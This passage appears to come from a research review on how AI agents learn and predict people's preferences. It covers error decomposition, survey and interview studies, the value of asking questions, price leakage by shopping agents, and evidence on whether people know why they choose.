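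The survey questions often have more than two possible answers, so the formula for pairs does not apply. The chance that a person gives the same answer twice, r, is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the answers. If p is the probability of the person's most common answer, then r is at least p² and at most p. The best possible accuracy is p, so it is between r and √r, or between 79.5% and 89.2%. Claude's normalised accuracy of 92% could therefore mean that it achieved anywhere from 82% to 92% of the best possible accuracy.

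Like a raw match rate, normalised accuracy needs a baseline. Always giving the most common answer in the sample was right 59.3% of the time, which is a normalised accuracy of 75%. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between this baseline and the best possible accuracy the agent closed. Claude closed between 45% and 67% of it.

The same data also put limits on the three parts of the error. Park and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions. Given the same kind of interviews and surveys as Claude, it predicted 75.2% of answers. A perfect reader would do at least as well, so at least 2.4 of Claude's 27.2 points of error were agent error. Between 11 and 20 points were irreducible, provided that people's opinions changed little in two weeks. The remaining 4 to 14 points are some mixture of agent error and information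 gap, and separating the two would take a better reader or a better interview.

### Mistakes with information the agent already has

Agent error is easiest to see when the agent has full information about what the person wants. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied preferences about how an agent should help, such as how much it should explain and whether it should ask before acting. These preferences concern style rather than outcomes, but the experiment isolates agent error unusually well. A language model played four users, each with a definite setting for every preference. The users were based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, with their names and workplaces changed.

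In one condition, the researchers put the correct setting and its definition in the agents' prompt, so the agents were missing no information. The agents nearly always selected the right setting but did not always act on it. On the five settings they found hardest, they selected correctly 96% of the time, but only 59% of their replies delivered what the user wanted. One agent, for example, chose to hide its reasoning and then added a section with three reasons for the date it had picked. Agents also explained too much after selecting a terse style, and asked too few questions when the user wanted to be consulted step by step.

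The simulated users had fixed preferences, so nearly all of the shortfall should be agent error. However, another language model judged whether each reply fitted the setting, and it may have judged some replies wrongly.

The main part of the experiment shows that an agent can also fail to use information it has stored. The agents worked with each user for 99 sessions over four simulated months and had to learn the user's preferences from their reactions. One user objected when an agent sent an unprompted reminder. All four memory systems stored this objection, but three of them failed to retrieve it when the agent next had to decide whether to contact the user, and the agent chose the most proactive setting. This mistake counts as agent error in the three-part split, because a perfect reader of everything the user had said would have avoided it.

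Agent error seems to be much smaller when the task is only to predict a choice. Ellis and Huang compared the agent that saw 13 lottery choices with a standard economic model of risk attitudes fitted to the same choices. The agent predicted 74% of later choices correctly and the model 75%. This suggests that the agent used the 13 choices well, but it doesn't show that it used them perfectly. The two made different predictions about a fifth of the time, and one of them was right each time, so a method that could tell which prediction to trust could have been more accurate than either.

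In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested a language model on much larger decisions. They wrote 28 short life stories, varied details such as income and age at death, and asked Americans which of two lives they would prefer for themselves. In one story, a country singer tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis. The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 choose between the same pairs, telling it only to answer as an adult American.

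| Prediction of a person's choice | Correct |
|---|---|
| Another person's choice | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering directly | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, after reasoning | 68% |
| What most people truly prefer | 71% |
| The same person's choice four weeks later | 74% |
| That person's own true preference | 85% |

Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated the 71% and the 85% with a model in which people follow a stable preference about 70% of the time and otherwise answer at random. Under this model, the version of GPT-5.4 that reasoned first had 3 points of agent error, 14 points of information gap and 15 points of irreducible error. The 3 points may be sampling noise, because they could not rule out that GPT-5.4 always identified the majority's preference.

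The 85% depends on the model's assumption that people answer at random equally often on every pair, which gives the highest possible accuracy for a self-consistency of 74%. If people waver mainly on hard pairs, as they did with lotteries, the best possible accuracy could be as low as 74%. The irreducible error would then be 26 points, and the information gap only about 4.

The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 a short intake containing each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and their answers to eight questions about matters such as the importance of a long life. The version that answered directly improved from 66% to 68%, while the version that reasoned first fell from 68% to 67%. A perfect reader cannot do worse with more information, so the fall, if real, must be agent error. Many of GPT-5.4's choices changed, so it did use the new information, but its answers also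 became more erratic.

A model can predict most of people's choices and still misjudge their trade-offs. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated how much income people would give up for a longer life or to avoid hardship at work, and did the same for GPT-5.4. When the model answered directly, it valued longevity 44% more than people did and avoiding hardship 32% less, though neither difference was statistically significant. When it reasoned first, it valued them 126% and 75% more than people did. Its predictions of choices were better when it reasoned first, even though its estimates of trade-offs were worse, because overvaluing longevity only changes the choice when the two lives are fairly close in overall value.

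Researchers can learn people's trade-offs even when people waver. If people choose at random a fifth of the time, every detail of a story appears to influence their choices a fifth less, but the ratio of income's influence to longevity's stays the same. But this study's estimates for people came from almost 30,000 choices and describe the average American. An agent that has five minutes with one person cannot collect enough choices to average out the noise.

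### Changing the target

The irreducible error depends on what the agent is trying to predict. Suppose researchers ask Ruth about every pair three times and score the agent against the answer she gives most often. In the invented example, the expert's accuracy rises from 82% to 87%, even though Ruth is as indecisive as before, because one stray answer no longer counts against it. With enough repetitions, the only remaining errors would be on the 15% of pairs where she has no usual favourite.

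If Ruth wavers deliberately, even those pairs may not be a problem. Suppose she wants an equal chance of getting the thriller or the Russian novel. An agent that tosses a coin for her will match her choice only half the time, but it still gives her the equal chance she wants.

Scoring the agent against Ruth's satisfaction next month is a bigger change. The expert now has to predict which book in each pair she would be happier to have read. The numbers below are again invented, and the rows are the same groups of pairs as before.

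| Share of pairs | Ruth's choice today | Expert's accuracy on satisfaction | Irreducible error for today's choice | Irreducible error for satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Usual favourite 95% of the time | 85% | 3 points | 9 points |
| 25% | Usual favourite 70% of the time | 70% | 7.5 points | 7.5 points |
| 15% | Either book equally often | 90% | 7.5 points | 1.5 points |

The total is 18 points for both targets, but the errors fall on different books. Ruth may be unable to decide between a thriller and a Russian novel, while anyone who knows her well can tell that she forgets thrillers within a week. No intake can help the agent predict which of the two she will choose today, but to predict which will satisfy her, it only needs to ask which books she still remembers fondly. With the new book by her favourite author, she may be certain that she wants it, but nobody who knows only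 her preferences can tell that its ending will disappoint her.

The total may change, because satisfaction might be much easier or much harder to predict than choice. Ruth's satisfaction depends partly on facts about the book that she doesn't know, so an agent that has read all five books could predict it better than she can, even if the agent knows less about her taste than she does.

How much error is irreducible also depends on what counts as "everything there is to know about her preferences." If Ruth prefers thrillers when she is tired, her choice looks random to an expert who knows only her general taste, but knowing how she slept would make it predictable. Asking her at the table, just before the trade, would remove some of the error that looked irreducible during a chat the previous evening. Some would probably remain, since most of the students who chose between lotteries still changed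 their minds within a few consecutive questions.

The irreducible error is also much harder to measure for satisfaction than for choices. Researchers can ask Ruth to choose from the same pair twice, but she can't repeat her first reading of a book. They could ask her to rate it in September and again in October, which would show how much her ratings vary, but not how much of her enjoyment an expert could have predicted before she opened the book.

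## What a longer or better intake can add

A longer or better intake could close the information gap, which accounted for 14 of the 39 points of error in the invented example. Ruth has limited patience, so the agent has to choose its questions well and decide when to stop.

### How much an answer can tell

Ten books can be ranked in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 different orders, and k yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. The base-2 logarithm of 3,628,800 is about 21.8, so a full ranking contains about 21.8 bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer whose two outcomes are equally likely. An agent that asks Ruth to compare two books at a time may therefore need 22 comparisons to find her order.

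That is still less than half of the 45 pairs, because the rest follow by transitivity. Long lists remain impractical, since ranking a hundred books can take 525 comparisons or more.

Finding only the favourite among ten books takes 9 comparisons, because each of the other nine has to lose at least once before the agent can rule it out, and each comparison has one loser. Four questions like "Is your favourite among these five?" would also be enough, since each roughly halves the list, and "Which is your favourite?" takes only one. But Ruth then does the comparing in her head, so her effort falls less than the number of questions does.

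By this measure, the chats in Project Swap conveyed very little about the ten test books. In the bell-curve model, 61% agreement corresponds to a correlation r of 0.34. The chats therefore conveyed at most −10 × ½ log₂(1 − r²), or about 0.9, of the 21.8 bits, which is less than the one bit a yes-or-no answer can carry.

Suppose the agent knows nothing about Ruth and asks which of two books, picked at random from the ten, she prefers. It ranks the book she chooses first, the other last and the remaining eight in random order. There is a 2/3 chance that she also prefers the chosen book to any given third book, so this ranking gets 57% of pairs right on average. A second question, comparing two other books, raises the average to 63%, which is more than the five-minute chats achieved. Ellis and Huang similarly found that two observed lottery choices were as useful to an agent as a written prompt.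 The calculation favors the two questions, because it assumes that Ruth knows the books and that her preferences are consistent. A chat about what she likes to read also helps with books that nobody has suggested yet.

The figure of 21.8 bits is far too pessimistic because it assumes that every order is equally likely. If all readers fell into two groups, each with its own fixed order, one question would reveal a reader's whole ranking. Real readers don't divide so neatly, but an agent that knows which books tend to appeal to the same people can still infer many of a reader's preferences from a few answers.

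A model of what Ruth cares about reduces the number further. Suppose each book is either fiction or not, long or short, and old or new, which makes eight kinds of book and 40,320 possible orders of them. If Ruth's liking for a book is simply the sum of what each feature contributes, only 96 of those orders are possible, and seven questions identify hers:

- Three questions establish which way she leans on each feature.
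- Up to three more establish which features matter most to her.
- One establishes whether the most important feature outweighs the other two combined.

The agent can use the same seven answers to rank a library of any size on the features they cover. But if Ruth likes long novels and short histories, the effect of length on her preference depends on the genre. An agent that scores each feature separately and adds up the scores will misjudge her, however carefully she answers.

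### What an answer is worth

An answer can carry a lot of information and still be useless to the agent. The *value of a question* is the expected gain in the final choice:

value of a question = expected value of the agent's pick if it asks − expected value of its pick if it doesn't.

Suppose a novel is worth 8 to people who love fiction and 2 to everyone else, while a history is worth 5 to everybody. An agent choosing a book for Ruth puts the chance that she loves fiction at 50%, so either book has an expected value of 5. If the agent first asks her whether she loves fiction, it can give her the novel when she says yes and the history when she says no. That raises the expected value to (8 + 5)/2 = 6.5, a gain of 1.5 from asking.

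If the history were worth only 1, the agent would choose the novel whatever Ruth said. Her answer would still carry a full bit of information, but asking would be worth nothing because the answer could not change the choice. In the snowboard purchase in Project Deal, asking whether the user already owned that exact model would have yielded little information on average, because most people would say no, but a yes would have stopped the purchase.

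The value of asking also depends on what the agent believed beforehand. If nine readers in ten love fiction, the agent will pick the novel by default. Asking is then worth only 0.3 on average, because nine readers gain nothing and the tenth gets a book worth 5 instead of 2. If the time and annoyance of answering amount to a loss of 0.5 for each reader, an agent that aims for the best average won't ask, and the tenth reader gets the wrong book.

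### When to stop asking

An agent should keep asking Ruth questions as long as it expects the benefit of asking more to outweigh the burden on her. If it applies this rule to one question at a time, it may stop too early.

Suppose Ruth's answer about fiction is right only 80% of the time, perhaps because she has just finished a disappointing novel. With even odds beforehand, asking once is now worth 0.9. Asking a second time, on another day, adds no value by itself. A matching answer confirms the agent's choice, and a conflicting one returns the agent to even odds, where both books are worth 5 and it has no reason to switch. A third answer can break the tie, which adds 0.29. If each question subtracts 0.1 from the total value, an agent that looks only one question ahead stops after the first, even though two more would add 0.29 and subtract only 0.2. A better agent compares stopping now with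 the best plan for several more questions.

Returns must eventually diminish because no number of answers can be worth more than perfect knowledge. Here, perfect knowledge is worth 1.5 and each question imposes a burden of 0.1, so the benefit of an intake with more than 15 questions can't outweigh its burden.

A similar calculation gives a rough idea of how long a chat should last. Suppose every five minutes were as informative as the first five in Project Swap, with independent errors. After m five-minute blocks, the correlation between the agent's scores and Ruth's utilities would be √(m/(m + 7.7)). As before, a random book is worth 5 to her on average and her favourite is worth 10.

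| Length of chat | Pairs right | Value of the agent's pick | Gain from the last five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 61% | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 minutes | 65% | 7.3 | 0.6 |
| 20 minutes | 70% | 7.9 | 0.3 |
| 40 minutes | 75% | 8.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 hours | 84% | 9.4 | 0.02 |

If a point is worth a dollar, and Ruth would pay 50 cents to avoid another five minutes of questions, she should stop after ten minutes. If she were choosing a house and a point were worth $10,000, the last five minutes of a two-hour chat would still be worth over $200. These figures are probably optimistic for long chats, because people repeat themselves and the model doesn't account for their wavering.

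### Guessing, and who pays for it

Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, study the choice between asking and guessing in a simple model. A user has n yes-or-no preferences, such as which sights to include in a holiday. Users come in two opposite types, say museum-goers and café-goers, but each preference departs from the user's type with probability p. The assistant knows how common each type is. It asks about k preferences and guesses the rest, getting B of them wrong, and the user's utility is

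U = n − k − B.

A question is therefore as bad as a wrong guess, so asking about one museum is worthwhile only if the answer also improves guesses about other sights.

With ten preferences and two equally common types, an assistant that asks nothing gets half its guesses wrong, so U is 5. If it asks one question and assumes that the other nine preferences match the answer, it gets each one wrong with probability 2p(1 − p). Expected utility is then 9 × (1 − 2p(1 − p)). This exceeds 5 when p is below 1/3. If people depart from their type more often than that, the assistant does better by asking nothing. A second question never helps here, for the same reason that asking Ruth twice about fiction didn't.

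Unequal groups make the conflict between users clear. Suppose 90% of travellers are museum-goers and p is 5%. The model gives these expected utilities:

| Policy | Museum-goers | Café-goers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing and assume museums | 9.5 | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| Ask one question and follow the answer | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

Asking nothing is the best policy for the average user, but it gives café-goers almost the opposite of what they want. Asking one question would nearly solve their problem but leave everyone else moderately worse off. An agent that learns from popular taste may score well in a test with many participants and still be nearly useless to some of them.

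Park, Donahue and Raghavan then give more weight to users who end up badly off. This can justify asking more questions, or a mixed itinerary that serves both types a little, but the effect eventually reverses. With 25 preferences, equal types and p at 10%, the best number of questions rises from four to six as this weight increases, and then falls to two. When the weight is extreme, the measure depends almost entirely on users for whom every guess is wrong. Asking fewer questions makes these users rarer, because the assistant guesses more preferences and is less likely to get them all wrong.

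They also tested the trade-off on 5,000 people's complete rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The assistant had to work out which two kinds each person ranked highest, with a penalty of 0.3 for each question and 1 for each wrong guess. On average, asking one or two questions was worse than asking none, asking three was better, and asking four was best. With a strong aversion to inequality, it was best to ask about all ten kinds. The first few questions helped little partly because of how the task was set up, since an assistant can get eight of the ten kinds right by guessing that none is in anybody's top two.

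The sushi test took every answer from the person's recorded ranking, so nobody gave inconsistent answers or lost patience. The model also assumes that the assistant knows the true distribution of tastes and that everyone finds questions equally tiresome. In practice, people with unusual tastes may be willing to answer more questions, since they have more to lose from a bad guess. To allow for this, an agent could show Ruth its first guess and ask more questions only if she dislikes it.

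### Better questions in the same five minutes

An agent can also try to learn more in a fixed amount of time. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) describes an approach called generative active task elicitation, or GATE. A language model asks a person questions, choosing each one based on the previous answers, and then predicts the person's judgements from the transcript. This is an early result, first released in 2023.

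They compared GATE with two ways of putting the person in charge of the explanation or restricting it to examples. In one, people wrote a prompt describing what they wanted. In the other, they labelled examples that an algorithm had selected as informative. Each intake lasted five minutes, after which the person and the model separately judged the same new cases. There were three tasks:

- **Recommending articles**, with 16 pieces from popular newspapers and magazines as the test.
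- **Moral judgement**, with 28 scenarios about whether someone may steal a loaf of bread.
- **Email validation**, meaning which email addresses a system should accept.

Open-ended questions from the model produced better predictions for articles and emails than prompts or labelled examples did. For the moral scenarios, they did about as well as prompts. People also reported that answering took less effort than writing a prompt or labelling examples, and that the questions raised points they had not thought of. Li, Tamkin and colleagues illustrate this with a reader who mentions science and finance in a prompt but mentions tennis only when asked about hobbies.

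The questions had to follow a set format because, in early trials of free conversation, the models repeated themselves or followed up on the latest answer and lost track of the task. Claude's chats in Project Swap suggest that newer models can handle a looser conversation, but a friendly chat may not be an efficient intake. The value of a question depends on the choice the agent will have to make, so an agent that knows which books are available should be able to ask better questions than one that asks about reading in general.

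Later research has concentrated on teaching models what to ask. Andukuri and colleagues (2024) trained language models to ask clarifying questions, and Li, Kim and Wang (2025) built a test of whether models can pick the right question in reasoning tasks. The largest use of model-led questions so far may be the interviews by Park and colleagues, in which an AI interviewer asked each person 99 scripted questions and about 82 follow-ups of its own.

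### Two hours of interview

The interviews by Park and colleagues covered childhood, work, family, religion and politics. The researchers borrowed the script from an existing project so that they could not tailor it to their tests. Each participant spoke roughly 6,500 words. The table shows how well Claude Opus 5.5 predicted their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey.

| What the prediction used | Correct |
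|---|---|
| Nothing about the person (the most common answer) | 59.3% |
| A short paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Basic facts such as age, gender and race | 60.4% |
| A random fifth of the interview | 67.1% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The whole interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

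The short paragraph helped very little here. Rusak and colleagues had more success with short descriptions of paid tasks, but their participants knew what the description was for. A paragraph about someone's background and personality can easily miss everything a particular survey question asks about.

The full interview raised the agents' score 9 points above what they achieved with basic facts alone. A random fifth of the interview, equivalent to about 24 minutes, kept three quarters of that gain, so the other 96 minutes added only 2.3 points. Su's much smaller study found no reliable gain from an hour's interview, perhaps because a life story does little to predict answers about dilemmas.

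Random deletion differs from a short interview. It leaves fragments of every topic, including answers people gave only after an hour of warming up, whereas an interviewer with 24 minutes would have to skip or rush some topics. But a good interviewer would keep the most useful questions, and random deletion can remove them.

The choice of model mattered more than the length of the interviews. In an earlier analysis of 100 of the participants, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 64.0% with the full interview, about the same with 60% of the transcript missing, and 62.0% with 80% missing. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 5 points higher than GPT-4o from the same kind of transcript, about twice what Claude gained from the extra 96 minutes. Therefore, much of the earlier error that might have been blamed on missing information came from the agent.

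Different information also helped more than more talk of the same kind. Adding survey answers to the full interview raised accuracy by 3.4 points. The interviews better predicted answers about background, work, religion and well-being, while the surveys better predicted political and social attitudes. According to Park and colleagues, an interview contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and allowed some inference about another four in ten. For the remaining half, another hour on childhood and family would probably not have helped much.

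A long intake about someone's life may not reveal how they behave when money is involved, which should concern anyone building a trading agent. In five economic games, people divided real money or decided whether to trust a stranger with it. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from a two-hour interview and surveys missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for predictions from basic facts and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everybody. People's own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21, so there was room for improvement. The simulated players stayed too close to the choices that would earn the most money. Generosity towards strangers differs from taste in books, so this result doesn't show that interviews are useless for shopping.

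The study's main figures have changed since it first appeared. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) still cites the earlier ones, in which predictions from interviews reached about 85% of people's own consistency, compared with about 70% for predictions from basic facts. The current version uses a newer model and excludes 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. Its figures are 87% and 76%, so the interview's lead has shrunk from about 15 points to 11, mainly because predictions from basic facts improved. Several of the researchers have since founded or taken shares in companies that simulate people with AI, though they designed the study and collected the data before that.

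### Five hundred questions

Researchers call a model that imitates a particular person a *digital twin*. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia et al., 2025) presents a public dataset for building them. In four rounds, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions, taking an average of 2.42 hours each. The questions covered personality, reasoning ability, attitudes to money, well-known experiments in behavioural economics and what people would pay for various products.

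*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that twins built from these answers were about 72% accurate, or 88% of people's own consistency, which implies that people matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time. The interview results are similar but come from different questions, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a questionnaire or an interview is the better use of two and a half hours. We also can't tell how much the 500 answers contributed without knowing how well a model would have done without them.

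A later study, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), gave new questions to people from the same dataset and to their twins. This is closer to a shopping agent's task, because Ruth's next purchase won't be on the questionnaire. The twins distorted the people they represented. Park and colleagues later checked for several of these distortions, including drift towards stereotypes and failure to tell individuals apart.

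One of these checks compared each simulated person with a generic simulation that had no information about anyone. A simulation built from basic facts agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the actual person only 61% of the time. A simulation built from the interview and surveys agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the person 73%. The long intake made the model's answers more individual as well as more accurate, which is what people with unusual tastes need most.

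### The price of being well understood

The most obvious drawback of a long intake is the time it takes. Park and colleagues paid participants $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games. That much effort would clearly not be worthwhile for buying one $12 item in Project Deal. Park and colleagues suggest collecting such detailed information only when it will serve many purposes, and point out that an interview about fashion is of little use for predicting exercise habits. Ruth might reasonably spend an hour with an agent that will choose her books for years, if her taste doesn't change too quickly.

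A detailed profile may also reveal how much a person is willing to pay. In the earlier swap, if Ruth's agent can tell that Tom would pay up to $7, he will probably pay close to that, even though Ruth would have accepted $4.

*When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) tested whether a buyer agent reveals the most its customer would pay. The buyer agent discussed wireless headphones with a seller agent for up to four turns. Some buyer agents had a description of a customer with no dollar figure, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or a serious audiophile. Others had only a maximum budget and strict instructions to keep it secret. A separate model then read each conversation and estimated the customer's maximum. There were six price levels from $50 to $500, with 60 conversations at each level for both kinds of instruction.

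| | Customer description | Secret budget |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate when the target was $50 | $88 | $111 |
| Average estimate when the target was $500 | $510 | $222 |
| Rise in estimate per extra dollar of target | $1.00 | $0.21 |
| Average error | $48 | $92 |

The agents with descriptions revealed information about their customers by shopping as those customers would. The graduate student's agent deliberated at length over a $40 difference, while the audiophile's asked about technical details and ignored the price. Deleting every mention of the customer's job, possessions and circumstances from the conversations did little to prevent this, as estimates still rose by $0.93 per dollar. Removing all financial language from the original descriptions reduced the figure only to $0.85.

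However, the customers were fictional, and Alavi and Nozari decided what each of them would pay. The experiment therefore shows that one model could infer the price level the researchers had in mind for a type of customer. A real graduate student might happily spend $300 on headphones, and the seller's estimate for her could be badly wrong. Even for fictional customers, the estimates varied with the wording. Three descriptions meant to suggest $300 produced average estimates of $290, $386 and $480. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also used for every role, so the buyer and the reader may have relied on the same stereotypes.

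The comparison with secret budgets is also limited. Those agents knew only the customer's budget, so they asked generic questions and had little to reveal. An agent that also knew Ruth's habits might keep her budget secret but still shop in a way that suggested it.

The seller in the experiment charged fixed list prices and never used the estimates, but a real seller could use them to set prices. Suppose a short intake leads Ruth's agent to headphones that are worth $150 to her and cost $100, so she gains $50. A longer intake leads it to a pair worth $200 to her with a list price of $120, which would raise her gain to $80. If the seller works out what she would pay and charges $180 instead, she gains only $20, which is $30 less than with the short intake.

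Alavi and Nozari propose three defences but have not tested them. An intermediary could turn the description into a generic request before the seller sees it, the agent could present a different persona in each session, or a service could pool buyers so that no seller can link a conversation to a person. All three give up some personalisation. Ruth's agent might lose less if it asked every seller the same neutral questions and used her profile only to choose between their replies. It would have to collect and compare many more offers, though, and the agents in *Magentic Marketplace* tended to accept the first offer they received.

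## Preferences people have but do not state

Even a long intake misses *unarticulated preferences*, which a person acts on but does not or cannot put into words. The person might not state a preference because it seems too obvious, because they forget to mention it, or because they don't know they have it.

The traveller who asked for the cheapest flight assumed the agent would know that a very long layover was unacceptable. Ruth likewise won't tell her agent that she wants a book with all its pages, in a language she can read. Nearly everyone shares these preferences, so the agent can fill them in itself. Buying the flight with the long layover is therefore mostly agent error, since an agent that interpreted the request perfectly would have avoided it. The rare traveller who would enjoy twenty hours in Singapore has to say so, because the agent would otherwise assume the usual preference.

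Other preferences come to mind only when the person sees an option. Ruth may not remember that she can't stand novels written as letters until somebody offers her one. This creates an information gap, because the agent had no way to guess it. If she would have turned down such a novel last month, she already had the preference and forgot to mention it, rather than forming it when she saw the book.

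People may also follow a preference without knowing it. For example, Ruth may finish books with short chapters and abandon books with long ones, but believe she cares only about the plot. If the agent asks what she likes, her answer will be sincere but wrong.

### Whether people know why they choose

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports the best-known evidence that people misjudge their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers suggested that position had affected it, almost everyone denied it.

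People also said they were influenced by things that had no detectable effect on them. In another of the studies, 152 students read a scene from a John Updike novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving out the description made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read it thought it had added to the impact.

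Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their choices mainly by working out a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. If Ruth tells her agent she loved a novel for its setting, when the short chapters actually kept her reading, the agent will look for more books with the same setting.

Nisbett and Wilson's claim is narrower than people often assume. They accept that people know their own feelings, evaluations and plans better than an observer does, so Ruth's report that she loved the novel is good evidence, even if her explanation of why is not. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that people explain themselves accurately when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

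Later critics have questioned what the stockings show. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, point out that the shoppers may have compared the pairs one after another from left to right. If each shopper compared the best pair so far with the next one, found no difference and picked one at random, the right-most pair would be chosen half the time, because it only has to be picked once. The left-most would be chosen an eighth of the time, because it has to be picked three times in a row. Shoppers would then choose the right-most pair four times as often as the left-most without preferring stockings on the right, and a shopper who denied choosing by position would be correct. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy paper, argues more generally that sceptics have confused knowing how one decided with knowing what caused the decision.

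Better evidence comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between rental homes, or between films, that varied on nine features (for homes, these included size, kitchen quality and traffic). They then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices.

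For homes, the average correlation between the two was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. About half of these participants had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without those participants. For films, the average was 0.57. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices, and earned a bonus for accuracy, averaged only 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, so participants knew something about themselves that their choices did not reveal to an observer.

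People were less accurate in describing how they had combined the features. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified their method, such as weighing all the features or considering only the most important one. Guessing would have been right about 17% of the time.

An agent should therefore take Ruth's account of her tastes seriously, but the experiment made introspection easier than a normal intake does. Morris and colleagues told participants in advance to notice how they were choosing, then gave them a list of features to rate. In a chat about books, Ruth would have to think of "short chapters" herself. Participants' accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and their sense of their own insight did not predict it, so the agent could not learn how far to trust Ruth's account by asking how well she knows herself.

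### Choices compared with written instructions

In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, two Claude Opus 4.5 agents predicted each person's later choices, one from 13 earlier choices and the other from the person's written instructions. Participants had a reason to write carefully, because an agent might pick the lottery that determined their bonus.

| What the agent knew about the person | Match rate |
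|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The advantage of choices over people's own written instructions was small but statistically significant, and it appeared in both easy and hard pairs. Instructions raised accuracy by 6 points over that of an agent that knew nothing about the person, and choices raised it by 9, so instructions conveyed about two thirds as much useful information. The agent using instructions made mistakes on 29% of pairs, and switching to choices would have prevented only about a tenth of those mistakes.

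The two choices that worked as well as written instructions had to come from pairs that people disagree on. Nearly everyone answers easy pairs the same way, so those answers do little to distinguish one person's preferences from another's.

The instructions Claude wrote help explain the shortfall. Claude based them on each person's 13 choices and followed the same guidance the person had received. They worked about as well as the choices themselves, so language can convey nearly everything the agent learned from the choices. But people wrote 239 characters on average, while Claude wrote 1,546. People tended to use words like "highest" and "chance", whereas Claude more often wrote about "expected value". Some participants may have understood their own preferences well enough but lacked the patience or vocabulary to describe them.

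Not every model writes instructions this well. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the instructions it wrote scored 71%, no better than the ones people wrote themselves. GPT-5.4 scored 74% with Claude's instructions, so its lower score came from writing worse instructions.

An agent could also use both sources, but it would have to choose between them when they conflict. The predictions from choices and from instructions differed on 25% of pairs, and exactly one was right each time. Since the predictions from choices were 3 points more accurate overall, that 25% must split into about 14% where the choices were right and 11% where the instructions were. Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these conflicts and GPT in 49%. If Claude was equally likely to follow the instructions whether or not they were right, its match rate with both sources would be about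 72%, slightly lower than with the choices alone.

### Knowing which method to use

Choices gave better predictions for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, while the two tied for the rest. Much of this difference between people could be luck, though Ellis and Huang describe it as substantial variation. The two agents disagreed on only about three of the 13 pairs for each person, so one stray choice could decide which agent came out ahead. If choices had the same small advantage for everyone, winning 14 of every 25 disagreements, chance alone would produce a split of about 47% for choices, 31% for instructions and 22% ties.

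There is better evidence of a real difference in how consistently people treat risk. Many people prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but then prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second choice is the same as the first with both chances of winning divided by four, so expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, requires the same preference in both.

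Ellis and Huang counted up to four reversals of this general kind per person. With each additional reversal, predictions from instructions were 4.1 points less accurate, and predictions from choices were 2.6 points less accurate. The two methods performed about equally well for people with no reversals, but predictions from choices were about 7 points better for people with four. This is probably because people with reversals have more to explain. Someone who follows the standard theory needs to describe only their attitude to risk, while others would also have to describe how they treat certainty and small probabilities, which hardly anyone has practised doing.

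The participants also chose which of the two agents should act for them. Excluding ties, 56% chose the one that went on to predict them better, which is not significantly more than half. This is weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than it seems, because if luck largely determined which agent predicted better, even a person with perfect self-knowledge could not have chosen that agent reliably.

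People's beliefs about the agents are more informative, because averages over a whole group depend less on luck. Those who chose the agent with their instructions expected it to be more accurate, and on average they were wrong. Those who chose the agent with their past choices were right about which was better but greatly overestimated the difference. Ruth's agent therefore can't rely on her to know whether it should go by her instructions or her past choices.

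### Books, jobs and care

People's preferences among lotteries are unusually easy to learn from their choices. A few numbers describe a lottery completely, and a single number summarises a person's attitude to risk fairly well, so two choices reveal a lot. But if Ruth chooses one novel over another, the reason could be the author, the length, the period, the cover or a friend's recommendation. Finding out which could take many choices, when she could simply have said that she wants nothing over 400 pages.

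We also learn little from the experiment about preferences that people forget to mention. Participants had just seen 13 pairs of lotteries much like the ones the agent would face and could look back at them as they wrote, whereas Ruth has no such reminder in her chat about books.

A person's job history contains few choices, and the reasons for them are hard to infer. A nurse who has worked nights for ten years may like the quiet, need the extra pay or have had no other offer. Someone choosing a care home for a parent may never have made a similar choice, so the agent has little evidence except what the person says.

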